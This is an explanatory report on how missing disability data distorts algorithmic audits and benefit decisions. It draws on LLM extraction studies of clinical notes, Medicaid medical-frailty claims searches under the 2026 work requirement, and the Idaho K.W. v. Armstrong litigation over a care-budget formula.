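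When their data has no disability field, researchers often use diagnosis codes instead. *Retrospective cohort study measuring the disparities in post-COVID conditions* identified disabled patients from codes that clinicians entered in 2018 and 2019, and placed everyone without such a code in a "No disability" group. Ruth's agency made the same assumption when its software treated a blank as a zero. In the study, a patient whose doctor last coded her deafness in 2016 would have gone into the "No disability" group. Insurance claims have the same weakness because they also depend on codes.

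### What a language model can recover from notes

Much of the functional information in health records is in clinicians' typed notes. Liu, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Mobility Functional Status Ascertainment in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models*, tested how much of it the language model Llama 3 could extract. Human annotators marked every mention of five kinds of mobility in 600 notes from three US institutions, and found none in 288 of the notes (48 per cent). Walking appeared in 222 notes, and carrying or handling objects in only 11.

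Of the 222 notes that mentioned walking, 197 described a problem with it. Clinicians seem to write about mobility mainly when something is wrong. Still, it is risky to assume that patients whose notes do not mention walking can walk normally, because a clinic may not see them when they have trouble. Ruth's clinic, for example, never saw her in the morning.

Liu and colleagues scored the model with F1, a single figure that combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when both are perfect:

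F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model scored 0.70 for finding mentions of mobility in separate sections of notes and 0.88 when the researchers pooled everything about each patient. The pooled score is higher partly because a fact missed in one place may turn up in another. Many of the errors were inferences. For example, the model concluded from a note of pain and swelling in the right hand that the patient had trouble handling objects. When the researchers accepted clinically reasonable inferences as correct, the pooled score rose to 0.96. Accepting them may be fair for research on large groups, but the lower score is arguably the better guide for a decision about one person's care, because the assessor needs to know whether someone observed the problem or the model inferred it.

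Some errors come from the definition given to the model. In *Automated extraction of functional biomarkers of verbal and ambulatory ability*, researchers wanted a model to identify people who could walk without any aid. The model at first included people who walked with assistance, so the researchers added an instruction to exclude them. A home-care agency that missed this error would have recorded people who needed help as independent.

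Estimating how much help a person needs is harder. In *Estimating Functional Independence Measure Scores From Japanese Rehabilitation Notes*, Nishiyama, Mine and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 164,039 therapy notes on 842 patients at a Japanese hospital. They asked it to score 18 activities, such as bathing and moving from bed to chair, from 1 (total assistance) to 7 (complete independence). The model could produce a score for only 33.2 per cent of note-activity pairs. Where therapists had scored the same activity on the same day, 77.7 per cent of the model's estimates were within one point of the therapists' scores.

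Repeating each patient's last recorded score was more accurate than using the model, with an average error of 0.65 points against 0.83 on the same cases. But this much simpler method needs an earlier assessment and cannot detect change, so the model might be most useful for spotting that a patient has improved or declined since the last assessment.

These were small models that hospitals could run on their own computers, and the best models of 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes. But two thirds of the possible scores were missing, probably in large part because the therapy notes did not mention the activity, even though such notes contain about as much functional information as any part of a health record.

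### How a 19-point gap shrinks to 1.4

Undercounting can also hide a model's bias from the people who check for it. Suppose an agency uses a model to make decisions about 1,000 people, of whom 200 are disabled. A survey identifies 120 of the disabled people and misses 80, and the model makes many more errors about those 80.

| Group | People | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled, found by the survey | 120 | 18 | 15% |
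| Disabled, missed by the survey | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Not disabled | 800 | 80 | 10% |

The true error rate for disabled people is (18 + 40) / 200, or 29 per cent. For everyone else it is 10 per cent, so the gap is 19 points.

An auditor who has only the survey's labels sees 18 errors among 120 disabled people, or 15 per cent. The comparison group includes the other 80 disabled people, so it has 40 + 80 = 120 errors among 880 people, or 13.6 per cent. The measured gap is about 1.4 points, which chance could easily produce with only 120 people in the disabled group. The auditor would probably report no clear evidence of bias.

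Most of the distortion comes from removing the worst-served people from the disabled group, which lowers the disabled group's error rate by 14 points. Adding them to the comparison group raises that group's error rate by 3.6 points.

A survey that missed 40 per cent of disabled people would distort an audit only slightly if the model's error rate were the same for them as for the disabled people it counted. If both rates were 15 per cent, the true gap would be 5 points and the measured gap about 4.5. If the rate for the missed people were only 5 per cent, the audit would exaggerate the bias, showing a gap of about 5.5 points when the true one was 1. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the reasons a survey misses people also make the model more likely to get them wrong. That could well happen with an illness that comes and goes, since a person might report no difficulty on a good day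 and also have little in her records. The measurement studies did not test any decision models, so they do not show how often it happens.

### Whether to collect more

Aboulafia and colleagues want organisations to collect disability data wherever they responsibly collect data on race, age or gender. Without it, they argue, nobody can tell whether a disabled person's complaint is an isolated case or part of a pattern. They consider incomplete data better than none for finding bias. This is reasonable as long as auditors do not take a small measured gap as proof of fairness. They also want organisations to collect only the data they need, use it only for the agreed purpose and delete it afterwards.

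One of Philippa Duell-Piening's objections in Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026) is that people with rare conditions are easy to identify. If a condition affects one person in 20,000, a city of 200,000 would have about ten people with it, and dividing them by sex and five age bands would leave roughly one in each group. A neighbour who knows of a woman in her thirties with the condition could find her row in a dataset without names. Duell-Piening adds that people can sometimes extract personal data from a trained model, and that rare information may be especially exposed. Deleting the original dataset would not prevent such extraction.

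She also doubts that more data would remove the bias, because disability varies so much that some groups will always be too small for a model to learn from. This is a stronger argument against collecting data for training than against collecting it for audits. An error rate based on ten people is unreliable, but a reviewer could read all ten decisions.

People may also have good reasons not to disclose a disability. According to Zhuang and Goggin, the results of the 1840 US census, which counted people it labelled "insane" or "idiots", were used to justify the unequal treatment of free Black Americans. Concern about unequal treatment persists in healthcare. *Disability disclosure in healthcare settings for individuals with developmental disabilities*, an interview study, found that all the patients and carers were comfortable telling a clinic about the disability, but their main concern was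 that it might lead to worse care or discrimination.

Stigma also keeps some people out of the data, though it is hard to say how many. Aboulafia and colleagues cite a survey in which 64 per cent of adults had a health condition or impairment but only 12 per cent identified as disabled. Stigma cannot explain the whole difference, because many health conditions are not disabling.

Data about a person's disability usually count as health data, which EU law protects strictly. Under Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the developer of a high-risk system may use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. The developer must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also control access to the data,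 keep them from other organisations, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The exception does not cover using the data to decide somebody's claim.

The European Commission has proposed a new Article 4a that would extend this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Duell-Piening's article, dated 17 July 2026, still describes it as a proposal. She fears such changes will encourage organisations to gather more sensitive data, and cites European human rights bodies that share this concern. Neither version would help an auditor much where the records have no disability field, because there would be no disability data to use.

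People have more reason to disclose a disability when they get something in return. In the trial by Oshita and colleagues, clinics ask patients two questions about hearing and communication and can then offer them a hearing amplifier or a communication board.

An audit offers no direct benefit to people who disclose a disability. An agency could ask a sample of people to volunteer this information and keep their answers from caseworkers, which would address some privacy objections. But those with the most reason to distrust the agency would be the most likely to refuse. If their distrust comes from mistakes the agency's software has already made about them, the audit will again miss the people it is most important to include.

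## Claims counts: finding medically frail adults for a Medicaid exemption

From January 2027, a US law will require many adults on Medicaid to work, volunteer or study. States must exempt people who are "medically frail", and most intend to look for them first in insurance claims, according to Manatt's *How Health Information Exchanges Can Identify Medically Frail Work Requirement Exemptions*. The search is a simple kind of AI analytics that uses a list of codes and rules for counting them. Depending on the rules, a search of the same records can classify three million or nine million people as frail.

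### The requirement and the exemption

The July 2025 law mainly affects people aged 19 to 64 who qualify for Medicaid on income, under the expansion that most states adopted after the Affordable Care Act of 2010. This group numbered about 20 million in the 2025 fiscal year. Unless exempt, they will need to do at least 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme, or study at least half-time. People who have Medicaid because they receive Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for disabled and older people with little money, are in a separate group. The exemption therefore matters mainly to people whose disability no agency has yet recognised.

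The law counts people as medically frail if they are blind or disabled under Social Security's definition, or have a substance use disorder, a disabling mental disorder, or a serious or complex medical condition. It also counts anyone with a physical, intellectual or developmental disability that significantly impairs an activity of daily living.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, told states how to apply the exemption in an interim final rule, *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (CMS, 2026). States must check the data they already hold, including claims, before asking for paperwork, and they may use only the past 12 months of records. The June 2026 rule required both a diagnosis and evidence that the condition "significantly impair[ed]" the person's ability to meet the work requirement.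 A federal judge struck down the impairment test in October, but the 12-month limit remains.

### From a bill to a label

A claim is a bill that a clinic or hospital sends to the insurer. It gives the date, the service and one or more diagnosis codes from ICD-10, an international list of diseases. To use claims to label people as medically frail, a state has to decide which codes count, how many claims a person needs and how far back to look.

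Ari Ne'eman, Adrianna McIntyre and Benjamin Sommers of Harvard's school of public health made these choices for a count they presented to state officials in March 2026. Their slides, in *Data and Analytic Approaches for Medical Frailty Exemptions* (Esty, Katch and colleagues, 2026), label the results preliminary. They accepted a diagnosis if it was likely to last at least six months, was not easily curable, and was likely to require ongoing medical care or limit a person's work or part in community life.

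The team began with 71 sets of rules that CMS had developed to find chronic conditions among people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Two physicians independently sorted the sets into those that definitely, possibly or never met the criteria, then resolved their disagreements. Where a set covered very different degrees of impairment, the team judged each code separately. This produced 6,129 codes. Another 1,042 came from lists that eight states used to identify medically frail people for a different purpose, deciding who could have a fuller package of benefits, which brought the total to 7,171.

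For most codes, a person then needed either one hospital stay or two outpatient visits on different dates. This threshold filters out people with milder illness, and probably some of the codes that doctors enter while ruling out a disease.

The lookback window can matter as much as the diagnosis. Marcus, a hypothetical 45-year-old with multiple sclerosis, is due to renew his Medicaid on 1 February 2027. His neurologist saw him as an outpatient on 12 May 2025, 20 November 2025 and 8 September 2026, and entered the correct diagnosis code each time. A two-year search finds all three visits and labels him frail. A one-year search finds only the September visit, so he qualifies if the state requires one claim but not if it requires two. A three-month search finds no visits.

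### What a shorter window removes

The Harvard team ran the search with four windows, first accepting any single claim and then using the stricter threshold.

| Lookback window | At least one claim | Stricter threshold | Share of population, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 11,422,224 | 8,976,319 | 32.82% |
| One year | 9,112,763 | 6,906,564 | 25.25% |
| Six months | 6,730,105 | 4,818,823 | 17.62% |
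| Three months | 4,919,491 | 3,282,374 | 12.00% |

Under the stricter threshold, searching one year of claims instead of two lowers the count from 8,976,319 people to 6,906,564, a drop of 2,069,755, or 23 per cent. The drop comes from the shorter search, not from people recovering.

These figures do not show that two million people will lose an exemption. The percentages imply a population of about 27.35 million, which the slides do not define and which exceeds the roughly 20 million people in the expansion group. If the same percentages held for 20 million people, the shorter window would remove about 1.5 million. States must also give people whom the search misses another way to qualify.

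Requiring more than one claim removes 21 per cent of people when claims are counted over two years, but 33 per cent over three months, because someone who sees a doctor once or twice a year rarely has two visits close together. A stable condition that needs little treatment is therefore easier to miss than an unstable one, even if both prevent a person from working.

A state may also search a shorter period than it intends. Manatt points out that claims often take a long time to reach the state's system, particularly when a private insurer manages a person's Medicaid plan. If they take three months, a 12-month search covers about nine months of care. From 2027, most of the expansion group will also have to renew every six months instead of once a year. At her first renewal, a previously uninsured person will have at most six months of Medicaid claims, and perhaps only three months of them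 will be visible to the state.

### People without the right claims

A search of claims misses many new applicants because they have had no insurance and so have no claims. It also misses people who have Medicaid but cannot get an appointment, treating them the same as people too healthy to need one. Others see a doctor who treats the problem but enters a code that is not on the state's list. KFF's *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026), a brief from a US health policy research organisation, adds that people with functional limitations or behavioural health conditions may be harder to find in claims than others.

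Patricia Dennis, an official at Arizona's Medicaid agency, expected the requirement to apply to about 250,000 people in the state. About 72,000 of them, or 29 per cent, did not have enough claims in the previous 12 months for the state to judge whether they were frail. She gave these figures in a sworn statement attached to the *Declaration of Nita K. Klunder* (Klunder, 2026), which the states filed in their lawsuit against the rule.

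CMS forbids states to treat missing claims, or the absence of a particular code, as proof that someone is not frail, which is the shortcut that led to Ruth losing her hours. This rule is an important protection against a false description, but the person still has to supply the missing information. She may be the one least able to do so, because the usual evidence is a form signed by a doctor, and she may have no claims because she has no doctor.

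### Why a larger count may not be more accurate

Even complete claims would not show who can work. A claim records what a provider did and why the insurer should pay for it, but has no field for whether the patient can stand for an hour or leave the house most days. Claims contain even less information about what patients can do than clinicians' notes do. In June, state officials told reporters that they knew of no existing data that would prove someone's condition significantly impaired her ability to work. Kinda Serafi, a consultant advising states, said in KSL's *Too sick to work, but can they prove it* that the rule called for "information that doesn't exist in their systems."

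CMS suggested that states could use an acuity score as a proxy for frailty. The score adds up signs of serious illness in a person's claims, such as hospital stays and particular diagnoses, and the state treats everyone above a chosen score as frail. Consultancies already sell similar tools, such as the "Frailty Framework" that Milliman offers states, which combines claims data with risk adjustment, a method of estimating how much care people are likely to need. But a score built from claims largely measures the care a person has received. Someone with well-treated HIV who works full time may therefore have more regular claims than someone too depressed to work or leave her flat.

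Dennis based an argument about frailty on the number of claims people had. She reported that 34 per cent of the people affected in Arizona had 25 or more claims in a year and that 10 per cent had more than 100, and concluded that nearly half had moderate to high use of health care. But the 34 per cent already includes the 10 per cent, so the figure should be about a third. Heavy use of care makes a serious condition more likely, as she argued, but it does not establish what a person can do.

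For the same reason, the two-year count is not more accurate than the one-year count just because it is larger. Among 1,000 adults, the one-year search would label about 250 people and the two-year search about 330. If 70 of the extra 80 are frail people who rarely see a doctor, the longer window mostly corrects omissions. If only 10 are, it mostly adds people who have recovered or were never very ill. The totals are the same in both cases, so to find out which count is more accurate, researchers would have to interview or examine a sample of the people each search labels and a sample of those it does not, a check the Harvard count did not include.

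Some of the advice to states has the same weakness. The Center for Health Care Strategies' checklist, *Data and Analytic Approaches for Medical Frailty Exemptions*, suggests that claims and similar records may be enough if they capture the "expected prevalence" of exemptions. A state that expects 250 frail people in every 1,000 and finds 250 could still have missed 100 frail people and labelled 100 others frail by mistake.

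Someone whom the search wrongly labels frail keeps her insurance without having to work, while someone it misses has to prove her case and may lose her insurance if she cannot. That is a good reason to accept some false labels in order to miss fewer people, though how many to accept is a political question. States have an incentive to do the opposite. KFF notes that they could face financial penalties if auditors find that they exempted people without enough evidence.

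### Why CMS wanted more than a diagnosis

CMS's main argument starts from the premise that a diagnosis does not show what a person can do, which many disability scholars would accept. If a diagnosis were enough, the exemption would cover people who can manage 80 hours a month, whom CMS did not consider medically frail. It listed asthma, diabetes and high blood pressure among the conditions that would not usually qualify. It also pointed out that the medically frail are the only exempt group whose definition the law leaves to the health secretary. CMS also believes that work improves people's health and reduces isolation, so it thinks a mistaken exemption can harm the person who receives it.

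Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia sued in June 2026, arguing that Congress had already decided which conditions require an impairment test. The law applies one to physical, intellectual and developmental disabilities but includes no similar test for other categories, such as serious medical conditions. According to Dennis, CMS had repeatedly told states that it would not narrow the definition, and Arizona had spent nearly a year preparing a search based on diagnosis codes. She put the cost of meeting the new requirements at more than $16 million. When it announced the rule, CMS (2026) pointed to $200 million in federal grants for state systems and more than $600 million in support from technology companies.

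The American Medical Association (2026) also objected, telling the court that patients would suffer if they had to prove a significant impairment. Two months before the lawsuit, Arizona's Medicaid agency had spent a day discussing medical frailty with 75 leaders from health plans, hospitals and clinics. The leaders agreed unanimously that it was not practical for providers to fill in forms for hundreds of thousands of people. KFF reports that under New Hampshire's earlier work requirement, primary care providers often resisted signing forms saying that their patients could not work.

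CMS was right that codes measure function poorly, but the states were also right that they had no better measure. Requiring functional information would therefore have left patients and their doctors to produce it.

Applying the 12-month limit to everyone is harder to defend. CMS reasons that older records may not reflect a person's current condition, which is persuasive for a fracture or pneumonia but much less so for Down syndrome or a spinal cord injury, both of which CMS names as conditions that could qualify. The same rule forbids states from rechecking a veteran's permanent disability rating, yet it requires them to recheck medical frailty at least once a year, even when the condition cannot change. It also does not let a state sort its codes and use a long window for permanent conditions and a short one for those that heal.

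On 1 May 2026, before CMS had published any of this, Nebraska became the first state to introduce the work requirement. It released an index of thousands of diagnosis and procedure codes. According to an earlier KFF brief, the state searches existing members' claims before renewal and automatically exempts those with a listed condition. The index includes diabetes, which CMS listed a month later as an example of a condition that would not usually qualify. A local advocate told KSL that Nebraska would probably have to rework its system.

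### Taking a person's word for it

States can identify medically frail people who have no claims by asking them. In self-attestation, a person states under penalty of perjury that she is medically frail, and the state accepts her statement in place of records. Good questions could also cover what claims leave out, such as whether she can get out of bed without help. In the March session for state officials, Esty and colleagues recommended accepting these statements from new applicants, using claims at renewal, and asking for a signed form from a provider only when the claims are inconclusive.

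Self-attestation also produces errors. Some people may exaggerate, and CMS notes that others will not recognise that they have a qualifying condition even after answering screening questions. As in surveys, people whose support works well may report no difficulty.

Through 2027, a state may accept a person's own statement that they are medically frail whenever it has no reliable data. From 1 January 2028, it may do so only once during a continuous period of enrolment. In CMS's example, a woman who enrols in February 2028 based on her own statement must have claims or documents to support it when she renews in August. If she later develops a different condition, the state cannot accept her statement alone for that condition either.

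CMS expects the limit to encourage people to see a doctor, since their visits will then appear in the claims. This may work for people who have been putting off care. But it works only if a new member can get an appointment within about six months, or two where the state requires a second visit, the doctor enters a code on the state's list, and the claim arrives in time. The health leaders in Arizona were already worried about staff shortages and long waits.

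Some states will not accept self-attestation even before 2028. By March 2026, Arkansas, Hawaii, Indiana and Montana had told KFF that they did not plan to accept it, and North Carolina and Utah have since passed laws against it. In September, ABC News' *As work requirements kick in for Medicaid* (2026) reported that at least six states would require documents from people who say they are too sick to meet the requirement. In those states, a frail person without claims will need a provider's help from the start.

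### After the October ruling

On 29 October 2026, Judge Richard Stearns struck down the impairment test. He upheld the 12-month limit and the limit on self-attestation, according to AP's *Judge blocks Trump admin. Medicaid rule forcing sick recipients to prove frailty* (2026). He found irreparable harm in the states' need for "costly and intensive alterations to their eligibility verification systems", so the ruling does not establish how many patients would have lost insurance. He upheld the two limits because CMS had given a "non-frivolous rationale" for each, a much easier standard to meet than showing that 12 months is the right length. CMS could still appeal, according to *Judge strikes down CMS 'medical frailty' policy for Medicaid work requirements* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026).

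The ruling makes the Harvard counts more relevant. The team chose its codes before CMS published the impairment test, and a diagnosis could qualify because it needed ongoing care, even if it did not stop a person working. Where the ruling applies, states can again use this kind of search, but the 12-month limit restricts them to the one-year count, which is 25.25 per cent or less. Nebraska's approach would also fit the law as the judge read it, if his ruling reaches that far.

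On 13 November, CMS announced an optional grace period until 30 June 2027 (Landi, 2026, *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*). The requirement still begins on 1 January. States that use the grace period must check who meets the requirement or qualifies for an exemption, but will not refuse or remove otherwise eligible people for failing to meet it. States have until 11 December to tell CMS their choice (Inquisitr, 2026, *CMS lets states delay Medicaid coverage losses over work rule*). By 20 November, four states, including California and Connecticut, planned to use the grace period (Casolo, 2026, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*).

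CMS had projected that the work requirement would reduce Medicaid enrolment by about 2.3 million in fiscal year 2027, according to Mondaq's *CMS issues interim final rule imposing Medicaid work requirements for expansion populations*. That figure includes everyone who would lose or not obtain coverage, frail or not, and CMS made the projection before the ruling and the grace period.

States that delay will have six months to run their searches without anyone losing insurance over the results. During that time, they could phone a random sample of the people their searches did not label as frail and ask what they can do on an ordinary day. A few hundred calls would give a state a rough estimate of how many frail people it is missing, which it cannot get from the claims.

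## Court records: care budgets and hours in Idaho and Arkansas

Agencies rarely publish the data behind their care formulas, and some never check how well the formulas work. A lawsuit can force agencies to hand over internal records and officials to testify under oath, as happened in two US cases about home care. In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities challenged the software that set their yearly care budgets. In Arkansas, older people and adults with physical disabilities challenged an algorithm that set their weekly hours of help. Such cases are much better evidence of how the software can fail, and what officials knew about it, than of how often it fails, because they reach court when somebody has lost a lot of care and found a lawyer.

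### K.C.'s budget

In July 2011 Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare sent some people in the state's waiver programme letters cutting their budgets. They sued in January 2012, and about 3,600 people were in the programme when the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, became a class action. Judge B. Lynn Winmill's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), issued in the US District Court for the District of Idaho, explains how the department had calculated the budgets.

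An assessor visited each person once a year, also interviewed a guardian or relative, and looked at medical records. The assessor filled in a form of about six pages by hand and typed the answers into a computer. The options for using the toilet, for example, were independent, supervision, assistance and total support. The software started every budget with a fixed sum, called the constant, and added or subtracted dollars for each answer.

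For K.C., one of the plaintiffs, the constant in 2011–12 was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation:

$24,476.75 − $3,190.68 + $8,881.87 = $30,167.94

The software then made other adjustments to reach K.C.'s final budget. The calculation is a weighted sum like the one that set Ruth's hours, but in dollars. The deduction for age presumably reflected lower average spending on people of her age in the data behind the tool. It did not mean that anyone had found K.C. to need less help than other people.

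The software put the resulting amount in a letter, and the person then had to plan a year of services that cost no more than that.

Some of the inputs came from a separate test, the Scales of Independent Behavior – Revised (SIB-R). Over 13 pages, the assessor rated how well the person did tasks such as copying a circle or asking for food to be passed. Another four pages covered behaviour such as breaking things. The assessor then copied the scores onto worksheets by hand and added them up. Winmill noted that a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, so an addition error could affect the budget as much as a real change in the person's needs.

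### From 3,512 records to 733

The department built the tool from records for 2009 and 2010. The table shows how many records remained at each stage. The second and third figures are calculated by subtracting the numbers of discarded records the court reported.

| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| Original records | 3,512 |
| After removing about 1,300 that were plainly wrong | about 2,212 |
| After removing 643 whose Medicaid number matched nobody in the department's systems | about 1,569 |
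| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
| Usable by the software | 733 |

Between the third and fourth stages, staff dealt with incomplete or unbelievable records. One had a budget of $24 million, and others had obviously incomplete totals for paid claims. The software could not use the last 265 records because they lacked essential assessment answers. The department learned the reason only from a later analysis.

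Of the original 3,512 records, 2,779 (79 per cent) went unused. The court said 66 per cent of the original sample went unused, a figure that fits if the share is calculated from the roughly 2,212 records left after the first discard.

Discarding a $24 million budget is good practice, and a formula can be built without everyone's records. The department argued that its final sample was still statistically adequate, which would be a fairly good defence if the records had dropped out at random. Margins of error shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, so using 733 records instead of 3,512 would make them about 2.2 times as wide (√(3,512/733) ≈ 2.2). The formula would be less precise, but it would not be systematically biased against anyone.

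At least some of the loss was not random. Derrick Snow, the department's principal research analyst, found "a substantial difference" between the size of Region 3, which includes the city of Caldwell, and its share of the data. He attributed the shortfall to a change in how the region kept its database. If the same support cost more in Region 3 than elsewhere, a formula fitted mainly to other regions would set Region 3's budgets too low, and adding more records from the other regions would not help.

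The ruling did not establish whether this happened, or whether the 265 people without assessment answers had greater needs than the rest. Winmill reasoned more generally that so many known errors pointed to substantial unknown ones and to a lack of quality control. That is a good reason to distrust the tool, but it does not show whose budgets the missing records lowered or by how much.

Complete records might not have solved the problem either. The department needed both assessment answers and paid claims to build the tool, which suggests that it fitted the formula to past spending. If so, the formula would have underestimated the cost of meeting needs like those of people who went without care in 2009.

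### Ten to 15 per cent, and 62 per cent

The department's staff expected the tool to set some budgets too low. Jean Christensen, a programme manager, estimated that about 15 per cent of participants might need a higher budget than the tool calculated because of their level of need. Snow estimated up to 10 per cent. Among 3,600 people, that would be about 540 by Christensen's estimate and up to 360 by Snow's.

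Winmill treated the two estimates as a range and concluded that the tool would produce inadequate budgets for 10 to 15 per cent of participants. That conclusion is a little firmer than the evidence supports, because both figures were staff estimates and the department had never checked how many people had inadequate budgets. The true share could have been lower or considerably higher.

The department once offered a process called reconsideration, in which a person reviewed the tool's figure. Reviewers raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered, and the department responded by abolishing the process. People probably asked for a review mainly when their budgets looked too low, so this figure does not measure the tool's overall error rate. If 540 people had inadequate budgets, and all of them asked for a review and won an increase, there would have been about 870 reviews, covering roughly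 a quarter of all participants. The two sets of figures are therefore compatible. Reviewers may also have been generous. Still, they disagreed with the tool in most of the cases they examined.

In its defence, the department showed that the average participant used less than the authorised budget. Winmill replied that average spending can be below budget even when hundreds of people don't have enough. Suppose that ten people each have a budget of $30,000. Nine spend $27,000, and the tenth spends all $30,000 but needs $45,000. Average spending is $27,300, which is below the budget even though the tenth person is $15,000 short.

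The judge did not mention another flaw in the department's comparison. Participants had to keep their plans within their budgets, so average spending could hardly have exceeded the average budget, however bad the tool was. The cut to Ruth's hours hid her formula's error in the same way.

The department knew that it needed to recalculate the tool every year but had not done so. Christensen testified that the department had always meant to test the tool regularly but had stopped on legal advice while the lawsuit continued. The department kept using the tool to calculate budgets during that time.

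### Appealing against the tool

People who thought their calculated budget was too low could appeal. One of two programme managers then reviewed the file and could raise the budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. The state legislature had set this standard in 2011, but neither the legislature nor the department had defined it, so Christensen, one of the managers, relied on her own judgement. She expected documents about the individual, such as a doctor's or physiotherapist's report. If she refused an increase, the person learned of the refusal but not the reason.

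Penny Klossner, who coordinated services for participants, said that preparing an appeal meant spending hours gathering documents and persuading care providers to testify, and that the hearing usually took two to four hours. Most of her clients could not read the budget notice, and none could have prepared a case without a lot of help. In March 2015, 859 participants had no legal guardian and did not live with a close relative. In 2009, the department had stopped paying coordinators to advocate for people's unmet needs.

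A lawyer asked Christensen how the department made sure that someone with no family, guardian or willing volunteer could appeal. She answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything." An agency would be unlikely to put this in an annual report. The number of successful appeals would have been a poor measure of the tool's errors, because people with nobody to help them would seldom have been counted.

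In March 2016, Winmill ruled that the tool's unreliability violated participants' right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. To decide what safeguards the department owed people, he used the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, in which a judge weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. A care budget matters a great deal to the person, the tool often needed correcting, and written standards would cost little, so the test favoured more safeguards.

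He ordered the department to produce four plans:

- to improve the tool and test it regularly
- to define "health and safety" and say what evidence would meet the standard
- to find a suitable person who would commit to helping each participant with an appeal
- to let people see the relevant parts of their SIB-R assessments and use them in appeals.

Winmill dismissed the plaintiffs' claim that the programme's rules discriminated on their face against people with developmental disabilities. He also refused to rule that any cut made for budgetary reasons would put people at serious risk of ending up in an institution, because the risk depended on each person's disability and on what other help was available. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to correct the formula, and he left them to work on it together. He found the tool unlawful but did not decide what K.C. or anyone else should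 have received.

### Trade secrets and a publisher's manual

When the plaintiffs first asked why their budgets had fallen, the department said the reasons were trade secrets, according to the *K.W. v. Armstrong* case page of the ACLU of Idaho, which represented them. The court ordered the department to restore the old budgets until it could explain the cuts properly. A federal appeals court upheld that order in 2015, finding that a notice must give people enough detail to prepare a response. The parties later agreed that participants could inspect and copy the formulas and data behind their budgets, and the public could see the formulas too.

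Even when the formula is published, a participant who knows how many dollars "total support" adds might be unable to show that the assessor should have chosen it for her. Participants could look at specific SIB-R questions and answers but could not copy them, and the department would not allow the booklet at hearings. The booklet's publisher argued that copying would cause heavy financial losses and let people learn the test in advance. Winmill accepted that these concerns were real but thought the department could address them by disclosing only the scoring pages and worksheets under a protective order.

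The same argument came up over the replacement tool, the Supports Intensity Scale – Adult Version (SIS-A). An assessor and the disabled person discuss 49 items and try to agree on ratings from 0 to 4 for the type of support the person needs, how often they need it and how much time it takes in a day. The department planned to use these ratings to assign each person a support level. A table would then list the services and hours that someone with that level and living arrangement was likely to use, and the department would multiply the hours by its payment rates to set a budget.

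The publisher, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD), refused to let participants see the user's manual. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked the department to give it to people whose budgets had fallen, if they asked for it and signed a copyright notice. The lawyers did not want everyone to have it before the assessment. The department replied that its budget letter would already include every item, every rating and the scoring key.

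This was a better answer than "trade secret", because participants would have been able to see how the assessor had rated them. But the manual also sets out how assessors must conduct the interview, and anyone who believes her assessor did it badly needs to know those rules. In *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*, magistrate judge Candy Dale of the US District Court for the District of Idaho ruled in August 2023 that due process might require access to the manual, or parts of it, during an appeal. According to ACLU of Idaho's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Medicaid Program* (2023), she wrote that a complete ban "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process." The plaintiffs had also pointed out that AAIDD sold the manual on its public website.

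The ruling stood after the department asked the court to reconsider, but participants never got to use the manual in an appeal. AAIDD gave notice in April 2023 that it would not renew its contract with the department's assessment company, and it later refused to work with Idaho at all. By the ACLU's count, 20 other states and the District of Columbia were using the SIS, and a ruling from one federal court in Idaho does not require them to release the manual. Agencies could avoid Idaho's problem by asking whether a tool's manual can be disclosed before they choose it. In Idaho, nobody in the group that compared the options, which included the plaintiffs' lawyers, seems to have thought of this.

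### Waiting for a replacement

The court approved a settlement in January 2017. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016), the department promised to replace the tool and aimed to finish in two years. Until then, participants would keep their highest budget since July 2011, unless the old tool calculated a higher one. The department missed that goal and a later court deadline of June 2022.

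The department blamed the manual dispute and the conditions attached to extra federal money during the pandemic. It said CMS wanted it to run the old and new assessments side by side while those conditions applied. It decided that doing both would burden participants too much, so it waited. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill accepted that running two systems was unattractive, but faulted the department for making the decision alone, without looking for money to pay for both or asking him for more time. He found it "a close call" whether the department had substantially complied, but held it in contempt and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring.

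The plaintiffs also wanted the department to stop using the old tool during the wait, except for people who chose it, and to base each person's budget on the services it approved in their annual plan. The department said this would need legislative and federal approval and could lead to waiting lists, and Winmill agreed that the change would delay the permanent replacement. After more than thirteen years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

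In November 2024 the court appointed Ruby Moore as special master, an outside expert who helps the parties carry out a settlement and reports to the judge. Moore has worked with disabled people for nearly fifty years, according to the ACLU of Idaho. By September 2025 the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare had a shortlist of three assessments and planned to have adults with developmental disabilities and parents rate them, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!*. The department's *What's New* lists a final recommendation in February 2026, a report from the special master on 13 October and information about a pilot of an assessment called LON on 21 October.

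*The Fall of an Algorithm* lists Idaho's budget tool as abandoned, but Idaho was still using the old tool in March 2025. The guarantee of the highest past budget protects people who were in the programme before the 2011 cuts. People who joined later have no budget from before the cuts, so the tool the court found unreliable presumably set their first budget.

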